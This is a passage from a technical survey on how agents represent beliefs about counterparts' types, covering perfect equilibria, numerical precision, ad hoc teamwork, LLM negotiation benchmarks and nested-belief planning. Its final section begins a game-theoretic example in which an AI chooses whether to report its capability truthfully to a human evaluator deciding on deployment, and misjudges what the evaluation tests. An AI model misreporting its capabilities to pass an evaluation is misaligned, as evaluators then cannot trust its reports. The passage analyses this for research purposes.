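$$P(\text{continue})=\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon},\qquad P(\text{continue, then good})=\frac{\epsilon}{(1+\epsilon)^2}.$$

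Both shrink to zero, so a program that takes the two limits first has to divide zero by zero to work out what the player does after continuing. If it divides first, it gets $1/(1+\epsilon)$, which approaches 1, so the player chooses the good action. An agent updating on an event of infinitesimal probability likewise has to divide before it rounds $\epsilon$ to zero.

Ganzfried's result covers only zero-sum games. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) describes the complexity of computing proper equilibria in games with several moves as a problem that had been open for two decades.

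### Trembles of an ordinary size

Even ordinary linear programs are impractical for very large games, so poker software uses iterative methods, which improve the strategy a little on each pass through the game tree. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) adapts one such method to games in which every action has at least a fixed real probability. *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (2017), by the same three researchers, does this for *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), the best-known iterative method. The adapted version has the same theoretical bound on its errors as the original.

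Kroer and colleagues tested their method on five-rank Leduc poker. At each decision, they measured the player's *regret*, meaning how much more the player could have won by playing perfectly from then on. The worst regret was about 100 times higher for methods without trembles than for the new method, because methods without trembles gain little from improving play in situations they rarely reach.

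With a minimum tremble probability of 0.05 or 0.1, regret stayed fairly high because the player had to make so many mistakes itself. With 0.001, play in rarely reached situations improved slowly. Values between 0.005 and 0.01 worked best, but these are far from infinitesimal. If the trust-or-check agent gave hostility a probability of 0.01 and could lose 10 by trusting, it would give up as much as 0.1 in payoff to check, whereas an LPS agent would give up nothing.

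If the tremble stays fixed, the strategy converges to an equilibrium of the game with mistakes, not to a limit of such equilibria as mistakes vanish. *Last-Iterate Convergence to Trembling-Hand Perfect Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò, 2022) presents what it describes as the first iterative method proven to make the strategy itself converge to an extensive-form perfect equilibrium. The method shrinks the tremble during the run. To get this result, it also adds a *regularisation* term to the payoffs, which favours spreading probability evenly and ensures that each stage has only one equilibrium.

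The regularisation has to vanish faster than the tremble. In one example game, the second player has three options. Left and right give this player the same loss unless the first player makes a certain mistake, in which case the loss is 0.6 for left and 0.2 for right. A cautious player should therefore never choose left. If the tremble vanishes first, the two options become equally good, and the regularisation gives each a probability of 1/6. If the regularisation vanishes first, left gets a probability of zero and right gets 1/3, which is the correct solution. A program that drops its unlikely cases too early thus plays a weakly dominated option.

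The largest game in their experiments was five-rank Leduc poker, with 390 decision points per player. There the new method had lower average regret than both ordinary methods and versions with fixed trembles of 0.01 and 0.001. It was also about 100 times closer to an ordinary Nash equilibrium than the others. In an extended version of rock-paper-scissors, CFR came about 100 times closer than the rest. The authors know that their method eventually approaches a perfect equilibrium, but they don't know how fast.

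In *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025) adjust the tremble during the run based on how close the current strategy is to equilibrium at individual decision points. They prove that this method also converges, and report that it significantly outperforms earlier ones at finding both ordinary and perfect equilibria.

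### Where small numbers disappear

Computers usually store real numbers in a format with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. A 32-bit number in this format has 24 binary digits of precision. The smallest positive value is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, but the next number above 1 is about 1.00000012. The sum 1 + 0.00000001 is closer to 1 than to 1.00000012, so the computer rounds it to 1.

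Neural networks often turn scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function. The network computes a score, or *logit*, for each option, and softmax makes each probability proportional to $e$ raised to the logit. Software usually subtracts the highest logit from all the others first. An option 104 logits below the top then gets a weight of $e^{-104}$, or about $6.8\times10^{-46}$. This is less than half of the smallest positive 32-bit number, so it becomes exactly zero. The two common 16-bit formats, half precision and bfloat16, lose small numbers much sooner in at least one of these two ways:

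| Format | Rounds away when added to 1 | Softmax gives exactly zero at a gap of about |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | amounts below $1.1\times10^{-16}$ | 745 logits |
| 32-bit | amounts below 0.00000006 | 104 logits |
| bfloat16 | amounts below 0.0039 | 93 logits |
| 16-bit half precision | amounts below 0.00049 | 17 logits |

Some hardware replaces the smallest numbers with zero to save time, which lowers the limit for 32-bit numbers and bfloat16 to about 87 logits.

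Rounding can make it impossible to imitate an LPS with a single small number $\epsilon$. Suppose the trust-or-check agent handles both small and large sums. When checking costs 0.01 and a hostile counterpart could make it lose 10 million, an LPS agent would trust, and the imitating agent does the same only if $\epsilon$ is below $10^{-9}$. When checking is free and the possible loss is 10, the agent should check, because trusting is worth $1-11\epsilon$ and checking is worth $1-\epsilon$. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds both values to 1 unless $\epsilon$ is above roughly $3\times10^{-9}$, so no single $\epsilon$ works in both cases. In 64-bit arithmetic some values work, but each further level of the belief needs another, much smaller number.

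A programmer can avoid part of this problem by subtracting payoffs before weighting them. Trusting and running a free check have the same payoff against a friendly counterpart and payoffs that differ by 10 against a hostile one, so their expected values differ by $10\epsilon$, which a 32-bit number can store. Keeping a separate number for each level also works, because in both cases the program never adds a tiny quantity to a large one. Storing probabilities as logarithms keeps those of softmax options from rounding to zero.

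Long calculations run into numerical problems at much larger values of $\epsilon$ than single additions do. Farina and colleagues found that their ordinary-precision solver eventually failed once $\epsilon$ was below 1/500, so they switched to arbitrary-precision arithmetic, which is slower.

### Training with a strict order

Training adjusts a network's parameters step by step along the *gradient*, the direction that most improves a score. The score is a single real number, so a designer who wants to train an agent on a two-level belief might add the two expected payoffs and multiply the second by a small $\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is one in a million and payoffs vary from one episode to the next with a standard deviation of 1. Learning to make a free check would then raise the score by only 0.00001. Averaging over $n$ episodes reduces the noise to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the noise would be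 as small as the improvement only after about 10 billion episodes.

The designer can reduce the noise by simulating hostile counterparts and measuring the payoff against them separately. Even then, under strict priority, this second payoff should affect training only when no adjustment could improve the first. But the trainer estimates the first payoff's gradient from samples, and such an estimate is almost never exactly zero.

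Strict priority also requires abrupt changes in behaviour. An LPS agent always checks when checking is free and never checks when it costs anything. If a network takes the cost as an input and returns a probability of checking, that probability normally changes continuously with the cost, so a network that always checks at zero cost will also check at some small positive costs.

Training methods for ranked objectives deal with these problems by allowing some slack. Joar Skalse and colleagues developed several in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one, the agent learns what each action is worth for each objective, keeps the actions within a tolerance of the best on the first objective, and picks whichever of these does best on the second. In another, the trainer improves performance on the second objective while an automatically adjusted penalty keeps performance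 on the first from getting worse.

One could use such a method for beliefs by making each level of an LPS a separate objective. The first would be the expected payoff against friendly counterparts, and the second the expected payoff against careless and hostile ones. The methods were designed for ranked rewards, so applying them to beliefs is an inference from the similar structure of the two problems. If friendly counterparts never leak data, the first objective doesn't depend on what the agent does after a leak, so training would shape that behaviour only through the second. This matches the behaviour of an LPS agent, which drops its first level after a leak.

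The agent would still differ from a true LPS agent because of the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, it would pay 0.0005 for a check but not 0.01, whether the possible loss is 10 or 10 million.

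## How do learning agents represent a counterpart's type?

A designer needs a list of types to write down a belief about them, whether as an LPS or as ordinary probabilities. A learning agent has to infer something like a type from its counterparts' behavior and store it in a form its policy can use. Much of the research on this comes from *ad hoc teamwork*, the problem of building agents that can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination.

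*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) traces how the field's representations of types changed. In early systems, a type was often a hand-written program. Later, researchers learned decision trees from data, and one group collected its types from programs students had submitted for an assignment. Most systems used Bayes' rule to infer a teammate's type, as Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination does. In more recent systems, a neural network handles both the list of types and the belief updates.

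### A classifier over a fixed list

The smallest change from hand-written types is to keep the list of types and learn only how to identify a counterpart's type. AATEAM (2020) trains one network per type on records of earlier interactions, then uses these networks to identify a teammate's type from some of its behaviour. A designer can also train a single network on labelled interactions. It takes the history so far and returns a probability for each type, and the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The average penalty is lowest when the network returns the Bayesian posterior, with the type frequencies in the training data as the prior. As the history grows, the network recalculates the probabilities from the whole history instead of updating its previous answer with Bayes' rule.

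Those frequencies matter a great deal for rare types. In the earlier example, a counterpart delivers late with probability 0.1 if it is friendly and 0.9 if it is hostile. If one in a million training counterparts is hostile, a training run of 100,000 episodes has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. In that case, the network has no examples of hostile behaviour, and training pushes its output for "hostile" towards zero.

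The designer can instead train on equal numbers of friendly and hostile counterparts and correct the prior afterwards. After one late delivery, an ideal classifier trained this way gives odds of 9 to 1 for "hostile". Multiplying these by the real prior odds of 1 to 999,999 gives a probability of about nine in a million. The designer could also put several rare types at the second level of an LPS and use the classifier's odds to compare them within that level. So a classifier can represent a type as "possible but very unlikely" if the type is on the list and the training data contain enough examples of it.

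### A vector instead of a label

A learning agent can represent a counterpart's type as a vector computed from the interaction history, so it doesn't need a list of possible types. ToMnet (Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018), an influential early example, compresses an agent's past behaviour into a vector and uses it to predict what that agent will do next. LIAM (2021) builds such a vector into an agent that has to act. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes LIAM as having an encoder, which turns the agent's own observations into a vector, and a decoder, which reconstructs the teammate's behaviour from that vector. This training gives similar behaviours nearby vectors. The agent's policy then takes the vector as an extra input.

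With a recurrent network as the encoder, the update after each step has the form

$$z_t=f(z_{t-1},\,o_t,\,a_{t-1}),$$

where $z_t$ is the current vector, $o_t$ the latest observation and $a_{t-1}$ the agent's last action. The function $f$ is whatever training produced, so nothing guarantees that it agrees with Bayes' rule.

A single vector has no separate entry for how sure the agent is, but it may still contain this information. Suppose one seller is known to accept low offers half of the time, and another is equally likely to be the patient type (which accepts with probability 0.2) or the impatient one (0.8). Both accept the next offer with probability 0.5. After one refusal, the probability of acceptance stays at 0.5 for the first seller but falls to 0.32 for the second. An encoder that predicts well over many rounds therefore has to give these two situations different vectors. Training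 is much less likely to make it represent a type that appears in one in a million episodes, because doing so hardly improves its average prediction.

### A distribution over vectors

MeLIBA, also from 2021, makes the uncertainty explicit. It uses a *variational autoencoder*, in which the encoder returns a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. This is usually a bell curve, which the encoder specifies by a mean and a variance for each coordinate. In the standard form, training maximises

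$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid h)}\big[\log p(\text{behaviour}\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid h)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z\mid h)$ is the encoder's distribution after history $h$, and $p(z)$ is a prior over vectors. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the counterpart's behaviour, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. For one coordinate with mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and a standard normal prior, the penalty is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. It grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, so training discourages the encoder from becoming completely certain.

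A bell curve is positive everywhere, so the belief has full support on the set of vectors. A region that starts 4.75 standard deviations from the mean has a probability of about one in a million. A designer who wants to keep a small probability on a hostile type still faces two problems. First, if careless counterparts lie between friendly and hostile ones on some coordinate, a bell curve centred on "friendly" gives more probability to "careless" than to an equally wide region for "hostile". It therefore can't represent the belief "almost certainly friendly, but if not, then hostile". Second, full support on vectors doesn't guarantee full support on behaviours. The decoder has learned to interpret only the kinds of vectors that came up in training, so a vector far out in the tail may decode to ordinary behaviour.

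### Individuals within a type

All three representations group similar counterparts together, and the agent learns one response for the whole group. Xing and colleagues show that this can lead to a bad response even when the agent identifies the type correctly. In their example, a pet-boarding shop tries two ways of looking after cats. Of 1,000 cat owners, 600 are happy with the first way, while only 500 of another 1,000 are happy with the second. But when kittens and adult cats are considered separately, the second way is better for both.

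This is Simpson's paradox, and Xing and colleagues call its appearance in ad hoc teamwork *type confounding*. They also use real data on 700 kidney-stone patients, where each patient plays the role of a teammate and each treatment that of a policy:

| | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 recovered (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
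| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery is better for each kind of kidney stone but looks worse overall, because doctors used it mostly on the harder cases. An agent can misjudge which of two policies is better in the same way if, in training, it tries one mainly with difficult teammates and the other mainly with easy ones. Collecting more data this way would only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

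The proposed fix, CTCAT, reweights each result. If $\pi$ is the policy, $\theta$ the type and $n$ the individual, the weight is

$$w=\frac{P(\pi\mid\theta)}{P(\pi\mid\theta,n)}.$$

Doctors used open surgery on half of all patients but on only 24 per cent of those with small stones, so each open-surgery result for small stones counts about 2.05 times. Each one for large stones counts 0.65 times. The corrected recovery rates are 83 per cent for open surgery and 78 per cent for closed surgery. CTCAT learned values of 0.84 and 0.79. Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates each action's average payoff, learned 0.77 and 0.83, so it ranked the worse treatment higher.

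A second experiment used a hunting game in which two predators have to catch the same prey. The learner controlled one predator and chose among four policies, one of which was best with every teammate. When the researchers skewed the mix of teammates in training, LIAM, MeLIBA and two other methods drifted to whichever wrong policy the mix favoured. Observing the teammate for 15 steps instead of 5 raised their rate of correct choices by about 10 per cent, but they still trailed CTCAT by about 40 per cent, so a richer representation of the teammate didn't solve the problem. However, CTCAT requires each teammate's identity during training, and it assumes that nothing else influences both the choice of policy and the result.

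### Inference inside the context

The methods above represent the counterpart's type in a separate component. A *sequence model*, the kind of network behind language models, can work without one. It takes the whole interaction so far as its *context* and predicts what comes next. The model's parameters stay fixed during the interaction and, as in RL², any belief about the counterpart is implicit in its activations.

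Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained such agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 100 rounds per episode. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a simple opponent defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agents whom they were facing.

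Agents trained on this mixture came to cooperate with each other, with both of the learning algorithms that the researchers tried. In two comparison runs, agents ended up defecting. One left out the simple opponents. The other kept them but told each agent at the start what kind of opponent it had, including the simple opponents' five numbers. It seems odd that knowing *more* about the opponent should destroy cooperation, and the researchers explain it in three steps:

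1. An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to work out an opponent's strategy during an episode and settle on the best response to it.
2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned *extortion*: it made cooperation the frozen agent's best response while keeping the larger share of the payoff for itself.
3. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

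An agent that already knows its opponent's type has no reason to adapt within the episode, so the other agent has no adaptation to exploit and no pressure towards cooperation develops. The evidence comes from one small game, with ten repetitions per condition, but for that game it is good evidence that uncertainty about a counterpart's type can change what agents learn.

One of the two algorithms, *predictive policy improvement*, uses the sequence model both to suggest actions and to simulate how the game might continue. It multiplies the model's probability for each action by $\exp(\beta\hat Q)$, where $\hat Q$ is the action's average payoff in the simulations and $\beta$ sets how much payoffs count. The simulations reflect whatever the model has inferred about the opponent, but the model does not store a probability for any type.

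The training mixture, which again acts as the prior, gives some probability to every region of the five-number space, but some familiar strategies are very rare in it. An opponent that cooperates with probability 0.95 or more in all five situations comes up once in 3.2 million draws ($0.05^5$). The agent will hardly ever have met such an opponent, so it has to generalise to respond well.

### Hypotheses in language

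Negotiators talk as well as make offers, and a language model can use what they say as evidence about their preferences. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, do this for conversations in which two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. Each camper privately ranks the three goods, which makes six possible types. A language model with 8 billion parameters scores how well the conversation fits each ranking, and a separate program combines the scores with a uniform prior to compute a posterior. Cui and Lin limit how extreme the scores can be, so no single remark can rule out a ranking. They then train a second model of the same size to write the six probabilities as text, followed by its next move and message.

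The test used 1,054 turns from 150 conversations between people. The *Brier score* measures a belief's error, here as the average squared difference between the six stated probabilities and the true values, which are 1 for the real ranking and 0 for the others. A belief that is certain of a wrong ranking scores 0.333.

| Source of the belief | Brier score (lower is better) | Match with people's decisions to accept or reject (F1, at most 1) |
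|---|---|---|
| Language model with a separate Bayesian program | 0.085 | 0.897 |
| Model trained to write out the posterior | 0.114 | 0.908 |
| Even odds on all six rankings | 0.139 | – |
| Prompted model with 70 billion parameters | 0.194 | 0.947 |

The large prompted model did worse than even odds, partly because of how Cui and Lin measured its belief. They asked it five times and used the shares of its answers as probabilities. Five answers can name at most five of the six rankings, so at least one ranking always got a probability of zero, and none could get a probability between 0 and 0.2. Sampling a few answers is therefore a poor way to find out whether a model considers a type possible but unlikely. The model that writes out its posterior could in principle give a ranking a probability as low as 0.000001. However, it was somewhat overconfident. It gave the ranking it considered most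 likely an average probability of 0.73, but that ranking was correct 52 per cent of the time.

The system's updating was less Bayesian than its design suggests. When Cui and Lin had the scoring model rate only the newest remark and used Bayes' rule to combine the evidence, the best Brier score was 0.176, again worse than even odds. The system worked only when the model reread the entire conversation at every turn.

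*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model for a narrower task, translating each remark into a simple signal such as "prefers issue A". Six parties negotiate five issues about a sports facility, and only three of the 720 possible deals are acceptable to everybody. Each hypothesis about a party consists of a weight for every issue and a pattern of preferences over the options. Under a given hypothesis, the probability of the signal "prefers issue A" is the weight of issue A divided by the sum of all the weights. If one hypothesis gives issue A a weight of 0.5 and another gives it 0.1, the remark favours the first by 5 to 1. The agent multiplies this ratio by the likelihood ratio from the party's offers.

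All methods used GPT-4.1, and each ran 500 times. The error is the mean squared error of the leading party's estimates of the others' scores.

| What the agents do | All six parties agree | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate without estimating preferences | 37% | – |
| Ask the language model for the other parties' scores | 32% | 163 |
| Apply Bayes' rule to offers only | 56% | 189 |
| Apply Bayes' rule to offers and remarks | 62% | 159 |

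Adding the remarks helped. But agents that used the direct estimates agreed only half as often as agents that used the best method, even though the two sets of estimates were almost equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain the whole difference. The best method also assumes that people mean what they say. If a party bluffs about an issue to which the true hypothesis gives zero weight, the method rules out that hypothesis.

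In both systems, the designers chose the hypotheses, and language served only as evidence or a format. A language model could also propose a type that nobody had listed, such as "a seller who will walk away if insulted". To apply Bayes' rule to this type, an agent would still need a prior probability for it and a way to estimate how likely such a seller is to make each remark or offer.

### All agents' beliefs as one point

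If six parties each model the other five, the system has to maintain 30 models, and this number grows roughly with the square of the number of parties. Tasha Kim proposes treating the beliefs of all agents together as one point in a geometric space, so that changes in belief become movements of that point (*Geometric Belief Spaces for Robust Multi-Agent Belief Dynamics*, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026).

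Each agent starts with a probability distribution over possible states of the world. The method maps these distributions to three dimensions by combining a fixed projection with a second one that preserves how much the agents' beliefs differ. At each step, the beliefs move in the direction that best reduces both the disagreement between neighbouring agents and the mismatch between each agent's belief and what it has observed. Each agent compares itself with only a few neighbours, at most seven when there are 40 agents.

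In tests with up to 40 agents, the geometric method's time per update grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents ($n^{0.95}$), compared with $n^{1.80}$ for a method in which agents model each other's beliefs about third parties. In a search task with 15 agents, the geometric method and a baseline in which agents moved towards the average belief each succeeded in 8 out of 10 episodes.

The geometric method had its clearest advantage in a task where 40 per cent of the observations were misleading and four times as strong as the true ones. With this method, 95 per cent of agents chose the correct option, compared with 76 per cent for simple averaging and 73 per cent for a neural network. But the geometric method also used a formula that gives less weight to observations far from the group's average belief. The averaging baseline didn't use this formula, which needs only the beliefs and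 not the geometry, so the geometry may have contributed little. A formula like this would also give less weight to an agent that was alone in correctly noticing a hostile counterpart.

Kim's method represents only first-order beliefs. It could also represent beliefs about a counterpart's type if the states of the world included that type. For numerical reasons, the software keeps every probability at or above $10^{-10}$, so every listed state has a nonzero probability. But a type with a probability of one in a million would hardly move the point that represents the belief.

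### Does the agent use what it represents?

An agent can hold an accurate belief about a counterpart and ignore it. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 13 language models negotiate prices with a programmed counterpart. The counterpart's type consisted of its price limit, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Each model played the same 1,800 episodes and reported its beliefs about the type as it negotiated.

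Claude Opus 4.6 did best, capturing 69 per cent of the available gains in episodes where a deal was possible. GPT-4o-mini captured 19 per cent, while a simple rule that always conceded 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit captured 39 per cent. The accuracy of a model's reported beliefs didn't predict its results well. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but came ninth. The leading models' beliefs didn't become more accurate over ten rounds, and some models' beliefs became less accurate.

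The researchers then gave the models the exact Bayesian posterior in every round. This closed 18 per cent of the gap between the model's normal result and a computed optimum for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, and made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. When they revealed the counterpart's actual type instead, Opus 4.7 reached the optimum, while GPT-4o-mini still gained almost nothing. Evidently, Opus 4.7 could respond to a known type but could not turn probabilities over types into a good offer. A more refined representation of unlikely types would make little difference to such an agent's choices.

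Cui and Lin found a similar gap in their model that writes out its posterior before it acts. When they replaced the written posterior with certainty in the true ranking, the model changed its move on 1.5 per cent of turns, and when they replaced it with certainty in a wrong ranking, the model changed its move on 1.8 per cent. The model had learned to write good beliefs and make reasonable moves, but it mostly didn't base the moves on the beliefs, so its stated posterior usually doesn't explain its offer.

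When an agent doesn't report a belief, researchers often look for one with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some property from another network's activations. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), researchers used probes on agents that weren't explicitly trained to model their partners, and could predict from the agents' activations how fast a partner was at different tasks. The probes became more accurate as an episode went on, and worked best on agents that had trained with many partners. They were much less accurate on agents that couldn't influence what the partner did. The agents seem to have stored information about partners mainly when it could help them earn more reward.

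How well a probe works depends on what it looks for. *SkyNet* (2026) tried to recover the total value of an opponent's hidden cards from a planning agent for a card game. Those cards are part of the opponent's type in the full sense. The best version of the agent reached an $R^2$ of 0.168, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is equivalent to always guessing the average. The version without a belief component scored below zero. Very unlikely types are even harder to probe for, because if one counterpart in a million is hostile, a probe that always answers "friendly" is almost never wrong.

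An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines this difference in a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. A probe could read the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but injecting the activation difference associated with expertise at that layer had no effect on the output. The injection reproduced most of the effect of a real change in expertise only from about layer 36, where the probe could read little. There was no such delay between encoding and use when the partner's expertise was stated outright.

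*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in repeated games. In Llama 3.1 70B, the opponent's type suddenly became easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's own next action became easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. This order fits a model that uses the type to choose its action, but it also fits two separate processes that finish at different depths.

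When an intervention changes one move in a game, the counterpart reacts and every later decision starts from a different history, so measuring only the next choice misses these later effects. The experiments in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore remove a piece of information from the activations and let the game continue.

An agent can use its belief about an opponent even when its actions don't correlate with that belief. Suppose each player chooses A or B, and the agent earns a point for matching its opponent's move in half of the games and for avoiding it in the other half. If the agent expects A and uses that prediction perfectly, it will play A in the first kind of game and B in the second. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* points out that, across all games, the correlation between such an agent's predictions and its actions approaches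 zero.

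## How many levels of belief about belief can a trained system hold?

Most of the methods in the last section estimate what a counterpart is like or what it will do next, but not what it believes about the agent. A program's *nesting depth* is the number of levels of belief about belief that it represents. The designer of a planning program chooses this depth, but nobody chooses it for a trained network, and researchers have to infer it from the network's behaviour.

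### Planning with a model of the other agent's beliefs

When a single agent can't fully see its surroundings, researchers usually describe its problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation, and chooses actions to maximize its expected long-run reward. A standard example is the *tiger game*, in which one door hides a reward of 10 and the other hides a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's side with 85 per cent accuracy. With one move left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that the door is safe.

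An ordinary POMDP can only treat a second agent as noise in the environment. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, replaced the noise with a model of that agent. Their *interactive POMDP* (I-POMDP), which they first published in 2005, gives agent $i$ a belief over pairs of a physical state and a model of agent $j$:

$$IS_i = S\times M_j.$$

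Some of these models are simple rules, such as "picks every action with equal probability". Others are full types, with their own preferences and beliefs, and the agent assumes that such a counterpart acts optimally. After each round, the agent uses every model to predict what the counterpart did. It then works out what the counterpart would have observed and how this would have changed the counterpart's beliefs, so it has to compute the counterpart's updates as part of its own.

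In the two-agent tiger game, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one. Each agent also hears, with 90 per cent accuracy, whether the other's door creaked. Suppose the first agent has heard two growls from the left, so it assigns a probability of 0.97 to the tiger being on the left. It considers two models of the second agent equally likely. In one, the second agent is undecided and will listen, and in the other, it is confident that the tiger is on the left and will open the right-hand door. The first agent listens again and hears a third growl from the left and a creak from the right.

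If the agent were alone, three growls would make it 99.5 per cent sure that the tiger was on the left, and it would open the right-hand door. But the creak raises the probability that the second agent has just opened that door to 0.92. If it has, the tiger may have moved, and only the latest growl is evidence of where it is now. The probability that the tiger is on the left is therefore 0.86, and the agent should keep listening.

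### Counting the chains

In this framework, a level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state. A level-1 agent, like the one in the example, also has beliefs about level-0 models of its counterpart. A level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on. Level 0 therefore corresponds to first-order beliefs in a belief hierarchy, and level 4 to beliefs up to the fifth order.

Suppose each agent considers five models of the other at every level. A level-1 agent must solve five planning problems before its own. A level-2 agent has 25 at the lowest level, because each of its five models considers five models of its own. At level 4 there are $5^4=625$ chains of the form "my counterpart is of this kind, and thinks I am of that kind, and thinks I think...". Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi put the number of POMDPs to solve on the order of $M^l$ for $M$ models and depth $l$, so ten models at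 level 4 would mean about 10,000. Each POMDP is hard to solve on its own, and no algorithm can solve every POMDP exactly when the time horizon is unlimited.

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) reduces computation by sampling from the nested beliefs, but a sample of 1,000 models will usually miss one that has a probability of one in a million. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) instead has the agent assume that its counterpart plans as if everybody could see the state of the world. The computation needed to predict the counterpart then grows only linearly with depth, and the agent can solve the whole problem in polynomial time. But this assumption rules out a counterpart that is mistaken about the facts, and many of the nested beliefs that matter in practice are about such mistakes.

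### Training each level against the one below

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, build the levels through training instead of calculating them. They use a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two cooks stand on opposite sides of a divider. The cooks have 40 steps to deliver one of three salads, each of which needs an ingredient from both sides. They can't talk, so they have to settle on a recipe by watching each other. Training proceeds as follows:

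1. The researchers write three level-0 policies by hand. Each always makes its own salad and ignores its partner.
2. They train level-1 agents against these fixed policies. A level-1 agent has to work out which salad its partner is making.
3. They freeze ten level-1 agents and train a level-2 agent against them, without telling it which one it has met.

Freezing the lower level prevents the agents from inventing private conventions. When the researchers trained both agents in a pair at the same time, each agent succeeded in every episode with its own partner but in only 19 per cent of episodes with partners from other training runs.

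The level-1 agents learned to wait, and committed to a recipe after their level-0 partner in 85.5 per cent of episodes. The level-2 agents, which had trained with partners that wait, learned to go first, and did so in 79.6 per cent of episodes. If both agents wait, they can use up the 40 steps without cooking anything.

Biswas and colleagues trained several existing network designs with both training methods to separate the effect of the method from that of the design. The table gives the agents' success rates with level-1 partners they had not encountered before.

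| Design | How it represents its partner | Trained against level 0 | Trained against level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | A vector trained to identify the partner | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | Only the network's general memory | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | Memory trained to predict the partner's observations and actions, reset after each episode | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMx | The same, kept across episodes | 35% | 92% |
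| LILI | A vector trained to predict events in the previous episode | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL's own design | A vector trained only through reward | 63% | 82% |

Each design faced level-1 partners of its own design, so results are easier to compare within a row than between rows. Every design did better with nested training, but the improvement was statistically significant across partners for only four of the six. NestRL's own network was not the best after nested training, which suggests that the choice of training partners matters more than how the network represents them. Part of the gain is unsurprising because only the agents in the last column had trained with partners like those in the test.

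A harder version has six recipes, and each partner can make only two of them. NestRL succeeded in 77 per cent of episodes and the best of the other designs in 41 per cent, but in this version the other designs had trained only against level 0. The language model GPT-6.1, without any training on the game, succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes in the easier version and 33 per cent in the harder one. Its success rate there rose from 16 per cent in the first episode with a partner to 46 per cent in the fifth, so it learned something about what the partner could cook. In a study with 25 people, teams with NestRL delivered a salad in 79.6 per cent of episodes, against 52 per cent for teams with PACE.

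"Level 2" describes how an agent was trained, and these results don't establish that it holds a belief about its partner's beliefs. An agent can learn to go first because partners tend to wait, without representing why they wait. A stricter test would pair the agent with two partners that had behaved identically, then let one see the agent pick up a tomato and block the other's view. An agent with second-order beliefs should expect only the partner that saw this to fetch a carrot.

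### An AI that misreads its evaluation

In the cooking game, both cooks know what game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) models agents that disagree about this. It builds on *multi-agent influence diagrams* (MAIDs), which are graphs of chance events, decisions and payoffs. Arrows show what affects what, and what each agent sees when it decides. The incomplete-information version contains a set of *subjective models*, each consisting of a MAID and every agent's beliefs about which model in the set is true. Because the models refer to each other, two of them can describe an infinite belief hierarchy, as the rows of the haggling table did.

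In the paper's example, a human evaluates an AI and then decides whether to deploy it. The AI's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The AI knows its capability and reports it, truthfully or not. It gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not, and the human gets 0 for not deploying it. The AI is wrong about the rest:

| | The true game | The game the AI believes in |
|---|---|---|
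| Purpose of the evaluation | To test honesty | To test for dangerous capabilities |
| What the human sees | The capability and the report | Only the report |
| Human's payoff from deploying | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if the capability is low, −5 if it is high |

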